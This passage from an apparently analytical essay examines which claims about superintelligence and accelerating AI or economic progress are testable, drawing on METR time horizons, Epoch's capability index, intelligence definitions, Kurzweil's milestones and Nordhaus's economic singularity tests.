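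The panel question avoids arbitrary tests by leaving the decision to a vote. It passes Howard's test, since a clairvoyant can count votes, but it turns a forecast about AI into a forecast about what experts will agree on. The two are easy to confuse. In another question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. Its report then presented the answers as probabilities. But if everyone is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", they give "rapid" a zero chance of winning a majority, not a 30% chance. The institute revised its report after readers objected. One of the objections, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), also argued that the "slow" scenario already described something close to AGI, which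 left panelists who expected much less with no option that fitted their view.

### Four verdicts

A claim is testable now if data that people already have, or could collect today, would help decide between it and a rival claim. For example, researchers can test whether an AI model can complete three-hour software tasks four times out of five, and whether that holds beyond one collection of tasks.

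Other claims have a clear threshold but can be tested only after a stated date or event. On Metaculus, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 their median was 32.8 months, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from about nine months to eleven years. Nobody can score these forecasts until weakly general AI exists, which may never happen. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, given various hypothetical results. Such forecasts show where people disagree and which results would affect their predictions, but they are evidence only about opinion until one of the results comes in.

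A claim is "not yet defined" when it lacks a quantity, a scale or a threshold, and reasonable ways of supplying what is missing would lead to different answers. "Machines will become vastly more intelligent than humans" is currently one such claim. Temperature also lacked an adequate definition for a long time, and a better definition can move a claim into one of the first two groups.

Defining the terms of a claim cannot make it testable if the claim is not factual. Some non-factual claims are proposals about how to use words, such as the proposal to reserve "singularity" for an intelligence explosion. Others are value judgements, such as the view that the end of biological humanity would be a triumph. Facts are relevant to both kinds, and some arguments about them are better than others, but two people could agree on every observation and still disagree about the claim.

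Each verdict applies to a claim as worded, so a sentence that combines several claims may need several verdicts. "Superintelligence will arrive by 2045 and cure every disease, and people should welcome it" contains a dated forecast that needs a definition of superintelligence, a medical prediction that can be tested if such a machine appears, and moral advice.

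## Intelligence and superintelligence as measurable quantities

By definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Applying the word "greatly" requires a way to judge how far apart two minds are. Some writers go further and expect machines to be a thousand times, or several orders of magnitude, more intelligent than people. Testing these claims requires a much better measure than testing whether one system is more intelligent than another.

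### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal measure only ranks things. The finishing order of a race, for example, doesn't show how far ahead the winner was. An interval scale also measures the size of differences. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal measures.

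Calling a new AI model a bigger leap than the last one requires an interval scale, and calling it ten times better requires a ratio scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that existing measures of AI ability support little more than a ranking. If two people score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test, the first has 50% more correct answers, but we wouldn't conclude that she is 50% better at maths. The number of correct answers has a true zero and equal steps, but equal differences in score may reflect unequal differences in ability. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent in success rate may matter more than all earlier gains, while in scientific research even a low success rate could be transformative. The ranking usually still holds, so the person with more correct answers is probably better at maths.

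Choosing a quantity with clear units does little to make superintelligence measurable. Most people can repeat about seven digits from memory, and a trained memory athlete can repeat hundreds, but this doesn't make the athlete superintelligent. Similarly, the clear meaning of "a thousand times faster" doesn't define "a thousand times more intelligent".

### What an IQ of 1000 would mean

An IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people. Psychologists place the ranks on a bell curve and set its mean at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98% of people. The mean and standard deviation are conventions, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't 50% more intelligent than average. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are also equal only by convention.

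An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 10^784 would reach it. If psychologists ranked all eight billion people alive, the top person would score about 195. Nobody in any human population could hold the rank that an IQ of 1000 represents, and the score gives no indication of what its holder could do. People who use the figure for a future machine probably just mean that it would be very intelligent.

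### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using people as the yardstick. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they treat it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, the system whose intelligence Υ measures. An environment is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards and that a computer program could simulate, such as a maze or a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits about a millionth. An agent scores well if it does well in many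 environments, especially simple ones.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program eventually produces, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can even determine whether a program will ever stop. Researchers can only estimate the score from a sample of environments.

The score Υ also can't exceed 1, because Legg and Hutter measure program length in a way that keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1, and V is never above 1. An agent that scores 0.1 can double its score three times, to 0.8, but not a fourth time. Υ therefore can't grow exponentially forever or have a finite-time singularity.

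This bound is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because it follows from the decision to cap the rewards. It also doesn't show how far above humans a machine could score, because nobody knows the human score. If humans score 0.001, a machine could score up to a thousand times as much, but if they score 0.6, no machine could score twice as much.

Even the ranking of agents depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies with the language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some language brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Legg and Hutter's measure is exact, in Carnap's sense, once someone has chosen a language, but it provides no reason to prefer a language in which sensible agents rank highest.

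### Learning with less

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent in this domain.

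One program in the example needed 10,000 times fewer games, but that ratio covers only the number of games. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several inputs that a measure of efficiency might count, including training data, built-in knowledge, and computing power during training and use. Whether a system that needs less data but more computing power is more efficient depends on the exchange rate between the two, and there is no agreed rate. Nobody can calculate Chollet's full formula exactly, because it also uses the lengths of shortest possible programs.

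ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation Chollet co-founded, is a practical stand-in for his definition of intelligence. It places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is a strong result about efficiency within the test, but it leaves out everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition would count as experience.

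The overall score also depends on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% when the software let it carry forward notes it had selected, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for each model. The method comes from the statistics of modern IQ tests. Lewis gives the equation:

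score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, so many comparisons between models are indirect.

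Epoch chose the zero point and the unit size of its index. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index began and now scores 150 because Epoch changed the scale. The change is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but ratios between scores are meaningless because the zero point was a choice.

Equal steps on the index represent equal differences in ability only if the assumed S-shaped curve, once shifted and stretched, has the right shape for every benchmark. According to Lewis, other curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. Without the assumption about shape, researchers can only rank the models.

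Researchers could instead select benchmarks of equal steepness. A one-unit increase would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, which would give differences a definite meaning. But they would be differences in the ability to answer benchmark questions, so the problem with the maths test would apply here too.

Lewis concedes that another curve would change the fine details but leave the broad picture much the same. It therefore seems safe to use the index to say that GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4, but not to say that one small release was a bigger step than another. A more serious worry is that people write new benchmarks to suit current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

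The index also doesn't mark the human level. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on cognitive tests, but the two patterns match only loosely. A question that separates strong models from weak ones may not separate able people from less able ones. A higher index value alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become superhuman.

### METR's time horizon

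METR uses human working time as its unit. Its researchers ask people with relevant expertise to complete software tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and estimate how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which might be five minutes on a "two-hour task".

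*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR timed tasks for its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. People earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The models had no time limit. METR took the geometric mean of people's successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four counted as two hours.

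METR then fits nearly the same curve that Epoch uses:

chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, this simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

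Minutes have a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. But Lewis shows that treating the horizon as a measure of ability leads to a conclusion few people would accept. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. The difference is 426 minutes, so by this measure a single update added more ability than all AI research up to and including Opus 4.5.

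His explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady gain in ability will make the horizon grow exponentially. For example, he can recall a multiplication faster than a child can work it out, but he would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student answers quickly. Lewis finds that the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks.

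Taking the logarithm of the horizon doesn't quite solve the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten.

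Like an IQ score, a time horizon has meaning only relative to a specified group of people. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside participants on tasks taken from METR's code, so the same task could count as half an hour or five hours, depending on who was timed.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord points out that even people who agree on how to rank all AI systems may disagree about what numbers to give them. Chess offers a clear example. In the standard model of contests, each player has a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo ratings, which chess players use, are logarithms of these strengths, adjusted so that the numbers look familiar. Suppose a chess program doubles its strength every year:

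| Year | Strength | Logarithm of strength (base 2) | Elo rating | Chance of beating the year-0 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1500 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1620 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1741 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1861 | 89% |

The columns describe the same games, but progress is exponential in the second column, linear in the next two, and slowing in the last. Researchers sometimes contrast AI's linear progress in chess with its exponential progress in some other fields. Ord notes that this contrast may come entirely from the use of Elo.

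The ranking stays the same under any change of scale that keeps larger numbers larger. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. He finds that if one of two similar measures has a finite-time singularity, so does the other, on the same date. Strength and Elo are similar in this sense, because a quantity and its logarithm grow without bound together. People who disagree about whether to use a quantity or its logarithm can therefore still agree about whether it will grow without bound.

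This is of limited help with actual data because, as Ord cautions, his classification depends on what happens as a quantity goes to infinity, and every measurement so far is finite. Two similar measures can have very different shapes over any period that researchers have observed.

Some measures of the same performance grow very differently. A system that completes 90% of its tasks fails once in 10 tasks on average, at 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. The number of tasks per failure can rise without limit, but the success rate can't exceed 100%. If the success rate rises by one percentage point a year from 96% to 100%, tasks per failure go from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and become infinite in the fourth year. Tasks per failure then have a finite-time singularity, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on these tasks.

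Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates.

METR's time horizon can produce the same artefact, because a narrow measure can reach infinity when only a narrow set of problems has been solved. A model that never failed on any task of the kind METR uses would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be uncreative or unable to keep learning from experience. Ord makes the related point that even unlimited effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with software efficiency, might not produce good work in fields where no one has a clear way to score the results.

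### METR's scale runs out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR introduced a revised set of tasks and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. The new values were mostly within the old margins of error. Regnault looked for this kind of agreement between his thermometers, though METR's two sets had many tasks in common.

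Models soon reached the top of the revised scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the estimate of roughly five hours for Opus 4.5. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model had solved nearly everything in the collection, which contained few very long tasks, and because the human times for long tasks were more often guesses.

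METR published another update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week. The longer tasks allow the scale to measure more capable models. But where researchers have only estimated the human time, the unit depends on their judgement of how long people would take.

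METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on tasks with a checkable answer evidently doesn't carry over automatically to other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He attributes this partly to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a computer can mark. His comparison is stronger evidence against using the horizon to forecast useful work than against METR's measurements.

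Even for one model, the horizon changes with the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were different from METR's, so the ratio between this estimate and METR's figure of a week would mean little. Anyone who quotes a horizon for Astra needs to state which tasks it did and whether it could reason in writing. Astra had almost reached the ceiling of this test as well.

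### Superintelligence without a scale

Superintelligence can be defined by rank, without a cardinal measure of intelligence. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses ranks alone, and its highest level is for systems that outperform every human. The paper applies the levels separately to single-task systems and general ones. Ranking a system requires only named tasks, a rule for deciding who did better, and a named group of people to compare it with.

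"Greatly exceeds" is harder to express this way. A win rate can serve as a proxy but may exaggerate the difference. Lewis observes that the best chess engines would never lose to a human, so their odds of winning are effectively infinite. He thinks people would still hesitate to call the engines infinitely better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. Differences in time or cost are more informative when humans and machines can both do the task.

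| Claim | Verdict | What settles it, or what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system uses fewer actions than the median tested person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. | Testable now; true of GPT-6 Astra | A count of actions |
| AI systems design evaluations that METR's staff rate as highly as those of their own colleagues. | Testable now | Ratings by staff who don't know who designed which |
| One system outscores the best of 100 leading professionals in 95% of office occupations by 2045. | Testable at the stated date | Blind grading and a list of occupations |
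| A machine does a named team's work to the same standard in a thousandth of the time. | Testable now for any named piece of work | A clock and an agreed standard |
| A machine is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. | Not yet defined | A ratio scale for intelligence |
| A machine surpasses humanity as a whole in nearly all domains. | Not yet defined | A list of domains, and rules for how eight billion people compete as a team |

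Some of the measures stop working above the human level. A task that no person can complete has no human completion time, so METR can only guess where it belongs on its scale. Competitions between machines, like those between chess engines, can still rank them however far they are above people. People can also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a theorem whose proof a computer can verify line by line. But a research plan that takes twenty years to produce results can't be judged quickly by either method, so it may take that long to get the first evidence on whether a machine's plans are better than any human's.

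## Acceleration and the choice of what to measure

Progress in the same activity can accelerate by one measure and not by another. According to Rescher's law, which Sandberg cites, the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of the money invested, while second-rate findings may grow in proportion to the money. If total investment in a field multiplied by ten every fifty years, the total number of findings would grow exponentially, but each half-century would add the same number of first-rate ones. The claim that progress in the field is accelerating therefore can't be checked until someone specifies a quantity, a scale on which to judge its growth, and a period.

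### Kurzweil's law and his milestones

Besides the loop in which better methods produce still better ones, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns contains a second feedback loop. A process that becomes more effective attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself rises. In his model, knowledge W grows at the rate

dW/dt = c × N(t) × W

where c is a constant and N is the resources available for computing. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially, which makes W a double exponential. Sandberg asks why N should grow at a steady rate of its own, since more knowledge would presumably enlarge the economy that pays for the computers. With any positive feedback from W to N, the model has a finite-time singularity. The law alone therefore doesn't determine the curve, and Kurzweil needs data.

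Some of his data are milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. His charts plot how long ago each one happened against how much time passed before the next, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks towards the present.

Biased memory could produce the same line. Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate, but people forget most of the old ones and list one from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250 and so on. Each gap is half as long as the one before, even though the rate of events hasn't changed. Sandberg adds that recent events may seem more dramatic than they are, and that people can unknowingly cherry-pick milestones.

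Kurzweil responded in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and they showed much the same trend. This is a good reply to the charge that he picked the events himself, but it doesn't rule out memory as the explanation, because compilers who live at about the same time share the same recent past. Older lists would be a better check. The milestones in an encyclopaedia from 1900 should bunch just before 1900 if memory explains the pattern, and much less if history is converging on the middle of this century.

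Kurzweil also concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. That doubling time can only describe recent history. Thirty decades of doubling multiply a rate by about a billion, so if a paradigm shift happens every year now, they would have been about a billion years apart three centuries ago. The second feedback loop allows for slower doubling in the past, but then the ten-year figure describes only one stretch of the curve, and people can't simply extend it in either direction.

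Other lists of milestones give different dates. Gerald Hawkins used five "mindsteps" in human thought, with each gap a quarter as long as the last, and arrived at 2053. Laurent Nottale and colleagues used economic crises and arrived at about 2080. Robert Aunger looked at how systems control energy and found that the gaps had stopped shrinking over the past century. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, calls the usefulness of such fits "debatable", which seems too favorable. The claim that milestones are arriving faster is not yet defined, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as a milestone.

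### An S-curve or an exponential?

Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from several sources and assumed that the shorter the gap before the next turning point, the more complexity each one had added. An S-curve fitted the data best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and saw continued acceleration. Modis replied that the data weren't independent and criticized Kurzweil's method.

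An S-curve follows the equation

dX/dt = r × X × (K − X)

where K is the ceiling and r sets the speed. While X is small, K − X hardly changes and growth is nearly exponential. Take three curves that start at 1 and initially grow at the same percentage rate, one with no ceiling, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of 100. When the first reaches 10, the others are at 9.9 and 9.2, a difference that rough historical data would easily hide. When the first reaches 100, they are at 91 and 50. People who have only the early part of a curve can therefore fit almost any ceiling to it.

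Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that when one method is exhausted another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the whole chain keeps growing exponentially. Modis's argument requires the chain itself to have a ceiling. Exponential growth in anything that takes up space must eventually end, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume people can reach grows only with the cube of time. But this limit doesn't tell us whether the growth will end this century. Modis expects the gaps between milestones to lengthen from now on, while Kurzweil expects them to shrink.

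### How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

Forecasts with dates are easier to judge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009 and of 2019. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions, and volunteers rated a little over 40% of them true or weakly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, and volunteers rated about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half false.

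Forty per cent is respectable for detailed predictions made a decade ahead, but it is less than half the score Kurzweil gave himself. The scores are evidence against the strong claim of the accelerating change school, that smooth curves let people date new technologies with fair precision. They are much weaker evidence against the curves themselves, because many of the predictions were about whether people would buy or use something, and computing can become cheaper on schedule even if people don't adopt products such as glasses with built-in displays.

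One of his forecasts is still unresolved and has nearly everything a test requires. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a strict Turing test by 2029, under rules they had agreed on beforehand.

### People, ideas and output

The longest numerical series cover population and economic output. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), explained the first of these with two assumptions. More people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. And before modern times, population grew until income per head fell back to subsistence, so better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Together they give

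dL/dt = c × L²

for a population L, with c again a constant. The percentage growth rate is proportional to L, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The solution is a hyperbola, L = C/(T − t), which reaches infinity at the date T.

Kremer found that growth rates had risen with population over most of history. He also compared separate regions, a check that doesn't depend on the shape of one curve. Rising seas after the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology and population density matched their ranking by size.

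In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar hyperbola and, with some humour, calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. As Sandberg notes, population has not followed the hyperbola since about 1970. It grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s and has more than doubled since, so by Kremer's equation it should now be growing by more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

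The break refutes the extrapolation but not necessarily the idea behind it. People became richer and had fewer children, so Kremer's second assumption stopped holding, but the first may still be true. Sergei Kapitsa kept growth proportional to the square of population and added a limit on how fast humans can reproduce. The limit keeps population finite and puts the turning point at about 2000. A model is hard to refute if it gets a new term each time a prediction fails, though this term at least describes a real limit.

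Hanson fitted world output over two million years with three exponential modes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The growth rate is roughly constant within a mode, then jumps within less than one of the old doubling times. This model fitted better than a hyperbola, in which growth accelerates smoothly. If modes last for similar numbers of doublings, the next jump would come during this century. The last two jumps multiplied the growth rate by about 246 and 144, and another like them would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days.

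Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and the last doubling time is doubtful. A doubling every 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, while the world economy has mostly grown by 3–5% a year since 1950, so the figure can only describe a rate that the fitted curve was approaching. Choosing between Hanson's model and the hyperbola would require knowing whether the growth rate rose slowly during the farming era or stayed constant. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that ancient population figures are too unreliable to support much of a conclusion about this.

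### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, made the clearest attempt to make the singularity testable. He defines it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Cheap computing isn't enough to cause this. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940, but overall productivity growth had slowed, because people "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones and production needs labour, energy and materials.

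In his model, growth depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift from one input to another when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computers as computers get cheaper, and the inputs that improve slowly eventually limit growth. If it is above 1, the computers' share rises towards 100%. The economy is then almost entirely information capital (computers, software and the like) that produces more information capital, and its growth rate rises without limit, following a double exponential path.

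Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth stays ordinary for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar, but workers' share of the total shrinks toward zero.

He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices. They had shifted slightly away from such goods across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. He then applied six tests to production, using American data that end between 2012 and 2015.

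| What an approaching singularity would show | What the data showed | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, perhaps higher recently | Ambiguous | – |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a slowdown to 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | – |
| A rising share of income for owners of capital | A rise of about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About a century |
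| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | A rise, though not for computer equipment recently | Positive | More than a century |
| Rapid productivity growth in other industries, if official figures miss the gains from computing | No broad increase | Negative | – |

The dates are linear extrapolations. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share in the United States was roughly 40% in 2015. If it rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years.

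A straight line is an odd choice because Nordhaus's own model doesn't produce one. With his elasticity of 1.25, capital's share would rise from 40% by about 0.48 points a year if effective capital per worker grew by 10% a year. This is almost exactly the observed pace, and in the model it leads to explosive growth some decades before a straight line would. But rapid capital growth probably didn't cause the observed rise, because the fourth test showed capital growing more slowly than output, and nowhere near 10% a year. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement problems as other possible causes.

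Nordhaus (2021) is the published version. A summary in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also includes tests of whether capital is becoming very cheap and whether wage growth is accelerating, and neither test supports a singularity soon. Commenters compare his work with a projection by David Roodman, who fitted a model with random shocks to the long history of world output and found explosive growth likely around the middle of this century. One notes that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly recent data. Another suggests that slow growth tends to persist, which Roodman's model ignores, and that allowing for this would delay his date by at least 20 to 40 years.

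Newer data haven't changed the results much. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of income in American business outside farming fell from about 58% in 2016 to just under 54% in late 2025, the lowest in a series that began in 1947. Capital's share has therefore kept rising at about the pace Nordhaus projected. Output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year since 2019, faster than in the 2010s but more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. The claim that the American economy is already in the early stages of Nordhaus's singularity can be tested now, and the evidence is mostly against it. The tests provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion that hasn't begun, or one confined to a few laboratories, because national accounts measure economic output rather than what a machine could do.

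### AI trends since 2019

AI capabilities have clearly grown faster than productivity, but whether their growth is accelerating depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
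|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 figure for the revised tasks uses old estimates for the earliest models. All three periods end with the same recent models, so the first row includes the rapid growth in the third.

The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as dates. When METR revised its tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The revision alone made the trend since 2023 steeper. The January figures predate a March 2026 correction to METR's calculations.

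Errors in the human completion times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. These adjustments changed the horizons considerably, with failed attempts alone raising them by 28–47%, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which would affect the growth rate, and the analysis couldn't rule this out.

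The scale itself may also have made the trend steeper. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, so models could have crossed this range quickly without improving any faster. But the horizon also grew quickly above 30 minutes, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

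The choice of period changes the forecast. The three trends predict horizons of about 18, 34 and 84 hours a year after Opus 4.5, for which METR measured roughly five hours. Cotra likewise calculates that the slowest trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her own forecasts about AI and software engineering, she thought they were much too conservative. If recent models can finish tasks that take a person a working week, one of the faster trends seems to fit better, though METR has changed the tasks again since then.

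Even a faster trend could be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent pace to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their attempts. Once this spending takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget, so the post predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam's comparison uses a different quantity from METR's and covers a very short period, so both trends may be correct.

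Epoch's Capabilities Index shows one change of slope, followed by steady growth. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, is that it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

Anthropic's own version of the index shows a second change. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The two indices don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch tracks the best model from any company, while METR looked only at Anthropic's models and included unreleased ones. thezvi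 writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that its rate didn't change. The unreleased models make a higher rate the better description.

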